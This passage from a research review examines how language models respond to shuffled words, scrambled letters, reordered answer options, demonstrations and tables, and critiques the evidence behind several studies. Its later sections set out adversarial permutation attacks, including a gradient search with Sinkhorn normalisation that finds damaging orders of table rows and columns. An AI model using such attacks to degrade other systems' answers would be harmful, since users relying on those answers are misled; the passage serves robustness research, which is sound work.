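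Models trained with Forced Invalidation flagged between 92% and 100% of shuffled inputs as invalid across tasks in question answering, inference and grammar, and wrongly flagged at most about 3% of normal ones. Models trained on one inference dataset, MNLI, also flagged at least 93% of shuffled examples from another, ANLI. On DROP, a set of reading questions that often require arithmetic, standard models mostly kept their answers when the question was shuffled. After Forced Invalidation, they flagged almost all of these shuffled questions, and their accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same.

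The gains were smaller when the text was grammatical but misleading. Accuracy rose from 0.6% to 38% on HANS pairs where the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first, and from 2.7% to 11% on pairs where it is a complete grammatical unit of the first. Random guessing would score 50%. A random shuffle of a long sentence is almost always ungrammatical, so a model can learn to spot bad grammar without learning how word order determines who did what to whom. The improvement on HANS suggests that the model also learns some of this, but not enough to be reliable.

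The method also largely failed on part of SWAG, a dataset in which a model must choose the most plausible of four endings to a short scene. Shuffling the endings brought accuracy close to chance, as intended, but shuffling the opening sentence changed little. It is difficult to train a model to notice the word order of that sentence because a model that never sees it can still answer 60% of the questions correctly.

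### Evidence from 2026

Filling in a missing word depends much more on word order than the GLUE tasks do. Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, tested mBERT and XLM-R, two multilingual relatives of BERT, without fine-tuning. They hid one noun, verb, adjective or adverb in each sentence, rearranged the words, and checked whether the models predicted the exact missing word. XLM-R recovered 30% of the English words when the sentences were intact and 0.6% after a full shuffle. Across English, German, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, the two models lost between 91% and 98% of their accuracy.

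Milder changes also greatly reduced accuracy. Shuffling only the content words and leaving words such as "the" and "of" in place reduced it by 42% to 57%. Swapping grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object, reduced it by 46% to 77%, though this also moved more words. In Russian, XLM-R fell from 29% to 1.3%, even though the language marks grammatical roles with word endings and allows a fairly free word order.

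Shuffling here removes word order and also moves the gap to an arbitrary place in an ungrammatical string. People might not recover the exact word either, and Feldman and colleagues suggest a human comparison as a next step. The two models are also several years old. Still, the study shows that pretrained models of this kind rely heavily on word order, which fits the view that models' insensitivity to word order on GLUE comes largely from the tasks.

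Small generative models also depend on order. Liao (2026), in *Transformer as an Euler Discretization of Score-based Variational Flow*, shuffled the tokens in the first part of Wikipedia passages and measured how well Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama3.2-1B predicted the intact text that followed, using perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between).

| Share of the preceding text that was shuffled | Rise in perplexity across the three models |
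|---|---|
| Under 25% | 3% to 9% |
| 25% to 50% | 15% to 21% |
| 50% to 75% | 49% to 65% |
| Over 75% | About 4 to 6 times the original |

The shuffled part always came first, so when its share was low, plenty of intact text separated it from the predicted token. The small rise in the first row could mean that the models use distant text as a bag of words, or that they hardly use it at all. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a run with the early text deleted. Shuffling tokens also breaks up some words, which makes the disruption harsher than in the GLUE studies.

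Much larger models can still give the right answer from a complete jumble. Chang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, had three models write out their reasoning on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They then shuffled that reasoning and made the same model state the answer at once. Shuffling the lines changed accuracy by a point at most. Shuffling every word gave the following results:

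| Model | Original reasoning | Words shuffled | Tokens shuffled | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78% | 78% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 62% | 3% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-671B | 89% | 90% | 16% | 0% |

Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that models treat reasoning more like an unordered set of facts than a sequence of steps. However, the models only have to extract an answer that the text usually states, often several times, much like finding "thrilling" in a scrambled review. When they hid every occurrence of the answer, GPT-OSS's score fell from 91% to 73% with the lines in order and to 71% with the lines shuffled. GPT-OSS could therefore often work out the answer from the remaining steps in any order, but these tests kept the words within each line in place.

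The models don't simply pick the most frequent number. Adding the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer did not lower GPT-OSS's accuracy on word-shuffled reasoning. This may be weaker evidence than it seems, because 123 would usually have no connection to the rest of the working.

The result was different for programming problems, because a program has to be written in a particular order. When the words of each model's reasoning were shuffled, accuracy fell from 56% to 0.25% for OLMo and from 63% to 27% for DeepSeek. As with GLUE, whether word order seems to affect the model depends on whether individual words are enough to give the answer.

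Silently restoring the original order seems unlikely to explain much of models' ability to cope with shuffled text. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) measures how often language models recover scrambled expressions. For expressions they could explain well in normal form, they succeeded 18% of the time when no neighbouring pair had stayed together and 40% when two pairs had.

### Scrambled letters inside words

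Moving letters within a word changes the tokens themselves, whereas moving whole words mostly changes only the tokens' positions. If "person" is a single token, the model receives "peorsn" as different tokens with no built-in connection to it. People can usually read such text, though more slowly, if the first and last letters of each word stay in place, an effect known as typoglycemia.

Letter scrambling is a simple attack that needs no access to the model's internals. In *Mischief*, de Wynter (2020) scrambled the inner letters of words in GLUE tasks and tested BERT, RoBERTa, XLM and XLNet on the result. Performance fell by almost 20% on average when a quarter of the words were eligible for scrambling. Adding scrambled words to the training data brought scores back to about their original level. Later models handle scrambled text better without such training. *Typoglycemia under the Hood*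 (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) reviews earlier work in which GPT-4 was resilient even to heavy scrambling.

To find out how models recover the words, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, examined the internal representations of three Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. They took words of at least ten letters that normally form a single token and scrambled between a quarter and all of the inner letters, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", for example. At each layer, they compared the vector at the scrambled word's last token with the original word's vector, again by cosine similarity.

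The two vectors were unrelated in the first layer and grew more alike in later layers. Their final similarity was close to 1 when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but only about 0.5 when all of them were. In the 70-billion-parameter model, however, the similarity for heavily scrambled words declined in the later layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model starts treating these scrambled words as different words.

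Replacing some or all of the other words with underscores left the similarity nearly unchanged, even for the most scrambled words. Certain attention heads consistently gathered information from the pieces of the scrambled word, and more of them became active as the scrambling increased. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the form of the word, whereas people turn to context when the form is not enough.

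That conclusion may understate the role of context. Llama has a causal mask, so the vector at the scrambled word can't include anything from the words after it. Later tokens can attend to both the scrambled word and the text that follows it, but the measurement doesn't cover those tokens.

Sperduti and Moreo asked how much information scrambling destroys. They sorted the inner letters of every word in the British National Corpus alphabetically, so that "form" and "from" became identical. Only 1,372 of about 1.1 million distinct words, or 0.12%, merged with another word. Sorting all the letters raised the share to 1.27%.

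Some of these words are very common, but context usually shows which one is meant. BERT chose the right word about 97% of the time under either kind of sorting when the rest of the sentence was spelled normally. It did poorly on a few pairs with similar uses, correctly choosing "spectre" over "sceptre" only 39% of the time. The test shows how much unscrambled context helps, but it is weaker evidence about text in which every word is scrambled.

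The pair also trained small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia text with sorted letters. After equal training, the average GLUE score was 0.712 for normal text, 0.675 with inner letters sorted and 0.694 with all letters sorted. Four times as much training raised the inner-letter model's score to 0.709, though the normal-text model got no extra training. Sorting gives each word the same new spelling every time, so these models had an easier task than a model trained on words scrambled differently each time.

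## Reordered answer options and how they differ from position bias

The attack by Zong and colleagues targets answer options instead of words, and tries one order after another until the model answers wrongly. For a question q with a list of options A, it searches for the order A* that achieves the following:

maximise L(prompt(q, A*)), with A* in Π(A)

Π(A) is the set of all orders of the options, and L is a loss that measures how wrong the model's response is. Four options have only 24 orders, so trying them all takes less compute than a gradient-based search. Accuracy under attack is therefore the worst-case accuracy over all 24 orders.

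### Results of the attack

The table shows accuracy on MMLU before and after the attack for three models from 2023. For the last two columns, Zong and colleagues removed one or two wrong options from each question.

| Model | Four options | Three options | Two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 40.91% → 6.17% | 48.75% → 8.67% | 63.33% → 20.26% |
| Llama2-70B | 64.68% → 33.16% | 69.90% → 35.34% | 75.23% → 45.88% |
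| GPT-3.5-turbo | 64.81% → 40.39% | 70.80% → 42.99% | 79.30% → 50.82% |

Larger models usually held up better. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it took 8 orders on average to turn a right answer from Llama2-7B into a wrong one, and 17 for Llama2-70B. Losses also varied by dataset. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama2-7B lost 54 points and InternLM-20B only 2. Models that read images lost between 14 and 53 points on four other benchmarks.

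The group expected the attack to weaken when they removed wrong options, because fewer orders were left to try. Accuracy still fell sharply with two options, where an attacker can only swap them. A preference for one position could cause much of that fall. For example, a model might know 27% of the answers and pick the first option whenever it doesn't know. If the correct answer comes first half of the time, this model scores about 63% in the original order and 27% in the worst case. Llama2-7B's accuracy fell from 63% to 20%. With only one wrong option, the test also cannot show whether the arrangement of wrong options matters.

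All of these figures come from the probabilities of the option letters, not from written answers. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared the two and, according to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), found that written answers are more robust to reordering when the two disagree. The attack results may therefore overstate how often a user who reads the full response would see a change.

### Preferences for slots and labels

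Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, measured position bias by moving every correct answer to the same slot. Llama-30B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 53.1% to 68.2% with slot A and fell to 41.2% with slot D. GPT-3.5-turbo scored highest with slot C (74.2%) and lowest with slot D (60.9%). The favoured slot differed between models, even between sizes of the same model family, but each model tended to favour similar slots across subjects.

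An option's position normally determines its label, so the second option is always B. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues measured the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters of the correct answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points. When they shuffled the labels, so that B could mark an option in any position, it was still 5.1. When they removed the labels and asked for the text of the chosen option, it dropped to 1.0. They concluded that the bias comes mainly from the labels, with the model giving some letters a higher probability whichever options they mark.

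This evidence is weaker than it looks, because removing the labels also changes how the model answers, and some of the improvement could come from the new format. GPT-3.5-turbo had to write out a whole option instead of a letter, and for the open models Zheng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the full option texts. Several open models, including Llama-30B and Falcon-40B, also kept a clear imbalance without labels, which suggests a slot preference. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) repeated the label shuffling and found that its effect varied too much between models to rule out a slot preference. Models still favoured certain labels when rare symbols with no natural order replaced the letters.

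An ordinary reordering changes an option's slot and its letter at once, so either preference could help the attack succeed.

### Whether position bias explains the attack

Zong and colleagues tested models with the correct answer fixed in each slot in turn, and argued that position bias cannot explain their results. Llama2-7B scored at least 30.69% whichever slot held the correct answer, but only 6.17% under attack. They inferred that the arrangement of the wrong options around the correct one also affects whether a model succeeds.

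This compares an average with a worst case, and slot scores don't show how many questions a model gets right in all four slots. Llama2-7B scored 60.02%, 37.28%, 30.69% and 35.43% in slots A to D, and it could have done so without getting any question right in all four. The mean of these scores is 40.9%, the same as its ordinary accuracy. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar match in its own slot test.

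CircularEval gives a fairer comparison. It counts a question as correct only if the model picks the right answer in all four rotations of the options, which put that answer in each position once.

| Model | Lowest score in a fixed slot | Right in all four rotations | Right in all 24 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 30.69% | 27.26% | 6.17% |
| Llama2-70B | 62.43% | 48.18% | 33.16% |
| Vicuna-7B | 37.85% | 20.23% | 18.09% |
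| InternLM-20B | 51.05% | 34.99% | 29.52% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 56.55% | 58.21% | 40.39% |

If success depended only on the question and the slot of the correct answer, the rotations would expose every failure and the other 20 orders would add none. For Llama2-7B, those orders add 21 points of failures. The gap between its lowest slot score and its score under attack is 24.5 points, so they account for about 86% of the gap. The share is 51% for Llama2-70B, 25% for InternLM-20B and 11% for Vicuna-7B. The arrangement of the wrong options therefore matters in all four models, but for some of them it adds few failures beyond those exposed by the rotations.

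These shares are approximate. GPT-3.5-turbo did better on all four rotations together than in slot D alone, which is possible only if the two tests arranged the wrong options differently. The row for MPT-7B contains an error, since its score in slot A (0.82%) is lower than its score under all 24 orders (3.52%).

Position bias could be the cause even when the arrangement of the wrong options affects the answer, because a model that favours a slot also favours a wrong option placed there. Suppose a model scores the correct option 1.0 for its content, the best wrong option 0.65 and the other two 0. It then adds 0.3 for slot A, 0.1 for B and nothing for C, and subtracts 0.1 for D. The model picks the option with the highest total.

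| Slot of the correct option | Slot of the best wrong option | Totals | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 1.30 and 0.65 | Right |
| B | D | 1.10 and 0.55 | Right |
| C | A | 1.00 and 0.95 | Right |
| D | B | 0.90 and 0.75 | Right |
| D | A | 0.90 and 0.95 | Wrong |

The first four rows are the four rotations of one order, and the model answers correctly in all of them. It fails in the last row, where the correct option is in the same slot as in the fourth row but the best wrong option has moved to A. This model has the same slot preferences on every question. Zong and colleagues describe a real case that fits this pattern, in which swapping the wrong options in slots A and B made a Llama model switch from the correct answer to A.

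Their better evidence against a fixed preference is that correcting for an estimated preference between letters raised Llama2-7B's accuracy under attack only from 6.17% to 6.43%. If one set of preferences applied to every question, the correction should have helped much more. The preferences more likely vary from question to question, which would also explain why they partly cancel out in slot averages.

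### Close calls between options

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, conjectured that reordering the options changes a model's answer when the model is unsure between its top two or three options and position bias then affects which one it picks, in a direction that depends on the question. One example asks what most items in retail stores are even when they are on sale, and offers both "overpriced" and "expensive".

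The pair first measured worst-case and best-case accuracy. GPT-4 ranged from 48% to 90% on high-school chemistry, and from 84% to 97% on a logic task where it normally scored 92%. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, ranged from 2% to 72% on abstract algebra.

They then asked each model to rank the options by likelihood, and put the correct answer and its strongest rival in the two slots where placement mattered most. The difference between this placement and its reverse was 20% to 72% of the full range. They also kept the two most likely options in slots where placement mattered little and reordered the rest, which produced at most 38% of the range. This suggests that where the strongest rival appears matters more than how the other wrong options are ordered. However, fixing two of four options leaves only 2 of the 24 possible orders, so the range would have shrunk anyway.

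Their most direct check of uncertainty is less convincing. They asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, and the models answered yes for over 94% of the order-sensitive questions. They give no figure for the other questions, so the models may answer yes to most questions, order-sensitive or not.

Ok, Park and Lee (2026) provide stronger support in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, which tested 41 versions of open models on 12 benchmarks. Answers flipped mostly on questions where the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities. When a random question whose answer flipped is compared with a random one whose answer stayed the same, the first has the smaller gap between those probabilities about 85% of the time. The pattern also held among questions that a model got wrong in every rotation, so it does not arise only because hard questions flip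 more.

Ok and colleagues also proved an exact relationship between position bias and flips. Over a set of rotations, a question whose answer stays with the same option adds one choice to each letter. Only questions that flip can make the letter totals uneven, so

unevenness of letter choices = flip rate × positional skew

where unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers, and positional skew is the same measure for the flipping questions alone. Suppose one model flips on 50% of questions and chooses A on 40% of its answers to them, with 20% for each other letter. Another flips on only 10% but always chooses A on those. Both choose A for 32.5% of all answers and each other letter for 22.5%. A test of letter preferences would rate them as equally biased, although reordering affects five times as many questions in the first model.

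On questions with at least three options, correcting for a general letter preference cut the positional skew by about a third on average but left the flip rate almost unchanged. This fits the small effect of the same correction on Zong and colleagues' attack.

A model can have almost no overall position bias and still change its answers often when the options are reordered. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer on 22.5% of them, but the standard deviation of its accuracy across option positions was only 0.42 points. When they told Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, its standard deviation fell from 5.6 to 0.8 points, but the share of questions on which it changed its answer fell only from 55% to 53%. Some of these answer changes may be noise.

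Swapping two options can change a model's choice even when the model has almost no overall preference for either position. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each option, on pairs of political statements in both orders. Jev favoured the second position by 0.036 on the probability scale in one study and had almost no preference (0.003) in another. Swapping the order changed the winner 8.8% and 8.5% of the time, respectively. Repeating an identical request changed it only 1.4% of the time, so noise explains few of these changes.

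Reordering the options changed many more of Jev's answers on harder questions, but its accuracy stayed about the same. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, reversed the order of the options in 1,700 graduate-level and legal questions. Version 1.14 lost 113 correct answers and gained 120, a net gain of seven. The share of questions on which it changed its choice was 26 percentage points higher across eight different orders than across eight identical requests.

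### Changing the labels

Zong and colleagues also tested whether the same orders cause errors when the labels change. On ARC-Challenge, they compared how predictions responded to each order under different sets of labels. The correlation was 0.76 between capital and lowercase letters, but only 0.36 between capital letters and Roman numerals. Accuracy changed little. Switching from capitals to Roman numerals lowered it from 55% to 52% in the original order and from 24% to 19% under attack. Changing the labels therefore affects which orders cause errors much more than how many questions the model gets wrong under attack. An attacker who finds a damaging order for options marked A to D may need to search again if the application uses Roman numerals.

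The group suggests that models learned spurious links between labels and answer content during training. A simpler explanation is that when two options are nearly tied, a different label could change the model's choice without any learned link between that label and the answer. Comparing results from two prompts with the same labels but slightly different wording would help to tell these explanations apart. If the correlation between those results were also low, the effect would not be specific to labels.

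Another of their tests kept the options in the same order but changed their labels, and counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly with capitals, lowercase letters and Roman numerals. Llama2-7B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 40.91% to 25.70%, about as much as under the four rotations. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell only from 64.81% to 63.99%, but reordering the options cut it to 40.39%. GPT-3.5-turbo was therefore far more sensitive to order than to labels, which a general fragility to small changes in the prompt would not explain.

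## Searching for the most damaging order of examples and tables

An attacker can find the worst order of four answer options by trying all 24. Six demonstrations have 720 orders, which is still manageable for a small test set. But trying all 1.6 billion layouts of an eight-by-eight table at one per second would take over 50 years, and a nine-by-nine table has about 130 billion. For inputs of this size, researchers use the model's own gradients to guide the search towards a damaging order.

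### Early searches over demonstrations

The early work on demonstrations needed no gradients, because four demonstrations have only 24 orders and every one can be tested. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) put four labelled film reviews in a prompt, in every order, and asked GPT-2 and GPT-3 models to classify other reviews. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

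A larger model helped only on some tasks. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, averaged 93.9% accuracy on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points across runs that used different demonstrations and orders. On Subj, a test of whether a sentence is subjective or objective, it averaged 71.2% with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Adding more demonstrations made the GPT-2 models more accurate, but their accuracy still varied widely between orders.

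Good orders did not transfer between models. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion-parameter version. When Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy for two sizes of GPT-3, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.05. An attacker who found an order that lowered accuracy on one of these models could not have expected it to do the same on another.

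Most bad orders made the model give too many inputs the same label. To pick good orders without labelled test data, the group therefore had the model write sample inputs, and preferred orders under which its labels for those inputs were evenly balanced. On film reviews, this raised the average accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 66.8% to 81.8%. An attacker could presumably look for orders that produce lopsided labels instead, without needing gradients or correct labels.

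In newer models, the score on a whole test varies less with the order of the demonstrations. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and 14 open models of up to 27 billion parameters. For each task, they took 10 sets of demonstrations, put each set in 10 random orders, and measured accuracy on 500 questions. The standard deviation between orders averaged 2.0 points, almost as much as the 2.3 points from changing the demonstrations. For GPT-5-nano, the standard deviation between orders was 2.3 points.

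A model's total score can vary by only about two points across orders even when its answers to individual questions are much less stable. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting each of 500 questions right, and the outcome is drawn afresh for every order. Gains and losses on different questions would mostly cancel out, so the standard deviation of its score would be only 2.2 points. But if it were tested on 10 orders, it would answer just 0.6% of the questions correctly under all of them. Real models are far more consistent than this, but an attacker who can choose a separate order for each question still has much more to gain than one who must use the same order for the whole test.

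### How a gradient can search over orders

A gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each number the attacker controls. An order can't change by a small amount, because two items are either swapped or not, so the attacks on demonstrations and on tables both allow partial swaps during the search.

A permutation matrix is a square grid of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row and each column. The 1 in row i marks which item goes into slot i. For two items there are only two such matrices, one that keeps the order and one that swaps it:

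keep: [[1, 0], [0, 1]]

swap: [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

A doubly stochastic matrix has non-negative entries, and each of its rows and columns adds up to 1. Every such matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices (the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem). For example, [[0.7, 0.3], [0.3, 0.7]] gives 70% weight to keeping two items in order and 30% to swapping them. An optimiser can therefore use these matrices to move between possible orders in small steps.

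The optimiser also has to keep every row and column sum at 1 while it adjusts the entries. It works on a matrix of unrestricted numbers, takes the exponential of each entry to make it positive, and then applies Sinkhorn normalisation, which divides each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeats. Dividing the columns upsets the row sums again, but the error shrinks towards zero. *Matrix scaling, explicit Sinkhorn limits, and arithmetic* (Nathanson, 2019) sets out the classical result that this process converges to a doubly stochastic matrix for any square matrix of positive numbers.

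Take the matrix [[3, 1], [1, 1]]:

| Step | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Divide rows by their sums | 0.750, 0.250 | 0.500, 0.500 |
| Divide columns by their sums | 0.600, 0.333 | 0.400, 0.667 |
| Divide rows again | 0.643, 0.357 | 0.375, 0.625 |
| Divide columns again | 0.632, 0.364 | 0.368, 0.636 |
| Limit | 0.634, 0.366 | 0.366, 0.634 |

The limit can also be calculated directly. Multiplying a row or column by a constant changes the products of the diagonal and off-diagonal entries by the same factor, so their ratio stays at (3 × 1)/(1 × 1) = 3. A doubly stochastic 2-by-2 matrix has the form [[a, 1 − a], [1 − a, a]], so a²/(1 − a)² = 3 and a = √3/(1 + √3), or about 0.634.

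The result is 63.4% "keep" and 36.6% "swap". If the items are A and B, the first slot receives 0.634 times A's embedding plus 0.366 times B's. No real text has this embedding, but the model can process it because its first layer takes vectors as input. The gradient of the loss then shows whether a little more swapping would make the model do worse.

The search must end with a real order, so it has to push the matrix towards zeros and ones. One way is to divide the unrestricted entries by a small number τ, the temperature, before taking exponentials. In the example, τ = 0.1 turns the 3 into 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the diagonal entries of the limit rise from 0.634 to 0.996. But τ = 0.05 turns it into 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion, which is too large for the common 16-bit format float16, whose maximum is 65,504.

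Another way is to penalise entropy, −Σ D log D, summed over all entries of the matrix D. Entropy is zero for a true permutation and highest for an even blend. In the 2-by-2 case the maximum is 1.39, and the example's entropy is 1.31, so the penalty would push it strongly towards one order or the other.

If the matrix still blends several orders, it must be rounded to a single permutation. The Hungarian algorithm finds the permutation whose ones select the matrix entries with the largest sum. In the example, keeping the order gives 0.634 + 0.634 = 1.268 and swapping gives 0.732, so the attack would keep the order.

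### A network that proposes bad orders

Chen, Shen and colleagues apply this method to demonstrations in *PEARL*. They train a small permutation-proposal network, or P-Net, that produces a damaging order for a new prompt without a fresh search. An encoder reads the demonstrations together with the test input and its reference answer, and outputs one vector for each demonstration. With these vectors as the rows of a matrix H, the network computes

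R = g(H W Hᵀ)

where W is a learned matrix and g is a nonlinear function. The entry Rᵢⱼ is meant to capture how much harder the task would become if demonstrations i and j changed places. The network adds random noise to R and applies Sinkhorn normalisation at a low temperature, which gives something close to a permutation matrix. The noise makes it sample from many orders instead of settling on one.

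The language model then receives the reordered prompt, and training adjusts the P-Net to raise the model's loss. An entropy penalty keeps the P-Net from raising the loss simply by blending all the demonstrations until they lose their meaning. Chen, Shen and colleagues also use this network as an adversary when they train models to resist reordering.

They tested the attack on Llama-3-8B with two to six demonstrations and 100 samples from each of two tasks, a dialogue task and a set of "why" questions. Each sample had at most 720 possible orders, so they could also try every order and find the true worst case. An order counted as a successful attack if it reduced the score by at least 50% from the sample's average. Exhaustive search succeeded on over 50% of the samples in one task and over 80% in the other, and the P-Net came close to these rates.

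Chen, Shen and colleagues report a success rate of nearly 80% in their abstract, while an earlier workshop paper, *Simple Permutations Can Fool Llama* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2024), reported nearly 100%.

The scoring method probably inflates these rates. *PEARL* uses ROUGE-L, which scores an answer by the words it shares, in the same sequence, with the reference answer. A good answer in different words can lose half its score, so a search through 720 orders will tend to find such cases. On questions about tables, Dong and colleagues found that ROUGE-L matched human ratings poorly. Some of the successful attacks on demonstrations may have changed only the wording of the answer.

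More demonstrations raised Llama-3-8B's average score but could lower its worst case. *PEARL* gives exact figures for a version of the model that had received ordinary fine-tuning, averaged over four tasks:

| Demonstrations | Possible orders | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 57.3 | 49.4 |
| 3 | 6 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| 4 | 24 | 59.7 | 30.6 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 61.8 | 21.3 |
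| 64 | About 10⁸⁹ | 68.1 | 20.6 |

Part of the decline comes from having more orders to choose from. Comparing the same number of random orders in every row would show whether extra demonstrations make a model more fragile. The worst case seems to level off after eight demonstrations, but with 64 demonstrations a search can cover only a tiny fraction of the orders, so the true worst case could be much lower.

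### An attack on tables

Dong and colleagues extended the search to two dimensions in May 2026 with an attack they call Adversarial Table Permutation. It has no proposal network. Instead, it starts a new search for each table and question:

1. The attack sets up one unrestricted matrix for the data rows and one for the columns. Sinkhorn normalisation makes both doubly stochastic, and a fixed 1 in the corner of the row matrix keeps the header first.
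2. It blends the table's embeddings according to the two matrices. Position numbers and attention masks can't be blended, so the Hungarian algorithm supplies a true permutation for them.
3. The model reads the result with the question, and the attack computes the loss on the reference answer, L = −Σ log P(aₜ), where P(aₜ) is the probability of each correct token given the table, the question and the correct tokens before it.
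4. The attack adjusts both matrices to increase L − λ(H_rows + H_columns), where H is the entropy of each matrix and λ is 10.
5. After 20 rounds of adjustment, it rounds both matrices to true permutations and reorders the table accordingly.

The search takes about 10 seconds per question on one Nvidia A100 chip. The entropy penalty makes the attack slightly more effective. On the FeTaQA questions, the attack lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.30 to 0.18 without the penalty and to 0.14 with it. Doubling the penalty made the attack less effective (0.17), because the search then mostly sharpens the matrices instead of raising the loss.

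Gemini 2.5 scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how well it matched the reference. The model was not given the table, so the table's order could not directly affect the scores. On 500 examples, its scores had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with human ratings.

One example shows why word overlap would not have been enough. When asked which sports competition had the largest average attendance, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly with the original table. After the attack, it copied out most of the table with garbled numbers and failed to give the right final answer. ROUGE-L stayed at 1.0 because the copied rows contained the correct name, while the judge's score fell from 0.9 to 0.1.

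Dong and colleagues compared the attack with several simpler reorderings. The evolutionary search repeatedly combines and alters the most damaging layouts it has found and tests the results, using 30 queries in total. The table shows the scores of Qwen2.5-14B, one of the two strongest open models they tested.

| Reordering | WTQ | TATQA | FeTaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Rows reversed | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
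| Columns reversed | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| One random order of rows and columns | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Worst of 20 random orders | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Evolutionary search | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Gradient attack on rows only | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Gradient attack on columns only | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Gradient attack on both | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The full attack produced the lowest score for all 10 open models on all three datasets, but for Qwen2.5-14B the score was only 0.03 to 0.05 lower than with the best simpler method. Attacking rows and columns together can also do more damage than attacking them separately. On FeTaQA, attacking the rows alone lowered the score by 0.02, the columns alone by 0.05, and both together by 0.19.

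The paper's text reports that a random order lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on TATQA from 0.50 to 0.41, but its results table shows a drop from 0.49 to 0.28, which is more than twice as large. The figures in the text match the model's results on FeTaQA, so they were probably copied from the wrong table.

### Why a random order already does most of the damage

On WTQ, the full attack lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by 0.21, and a single random order lowered it by 0.14, or two-thirds as much. A single random order caused about three-quarters of the full attack's drop on TATQA and just under half on FeTaQA. An attacker with no knowledge of the model can therefore get much of the effect by shuffling the table once.

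A likely reason is that the original tables are in a helpful order, which almost any shuffle destroys. *FREB-TQA* (2024), a robustness benchmark for answering questions about tables, notes that most tables in such datasets have sorted rows. If a medal table lists the winner first, a model can answer "which nation earned the most gold medals" without comparing any numbers.

*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) reports almost exactly this behaviour in Neural Programmer, an early table model that answers questions by choosing a sequence of table operations. For the gold medal question, the model chose operations that selected a row by its position, without comparing the medal counts. Its accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23% when the rows of the WTQ tables were reordered.

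Sorting a shuffled table can undo most of the harm. Liu, Wang and Chen shuffled the rows of WTQ tables in *Rethinking Tabular Data Understanding with Large Language Models* (2023), and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 59.5% to 52.2%. They then showed the model the first three and last three rows, asked it to suggest a way to sort the table, and sorted it that way. Accuracy recovered to 58.7%. This suggests that shuffling lowered accuracy mostly by removing the table's structure, not by moving rows from their original positions.

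The results for reversed rows support the same conclusion. Reversing the rows moves almost every row, but a sorted table stays sorted and neighbouring rows stay together. Qwen2.5-14B lost at most 0.05 when the rows were reversed. The comparison with random orders isn't quite fair, however, because those also shuffled the columns.

The order of columns seems to matter more than the order of rows. *FREB-TQA* (2024) found this for GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 model. *MMTU* (2025), a benchmark of 25 kinds of table task, found the same for GPT-5, GPT-5-Chat, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, even though its column shuffling left the three leftmost columns in place. Dong and colleagues suggest that this happens because software turns a table into text one row at a time. Moving a column therefore changes the text of every row, whereas moving a row only changes where its text appears.

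Some shuffles may also change what a table means. TATQA uses financial tables, which often contain sub-headings such as "Current assets" that apply to the rows beneath them. A random order can separate a sub-heading from its rows. Dong and colleagues removed questions that depend on order, but that filter would not detect this separation, which could explain part of the drop on TATQA, where a random order lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.96 to 0.68.

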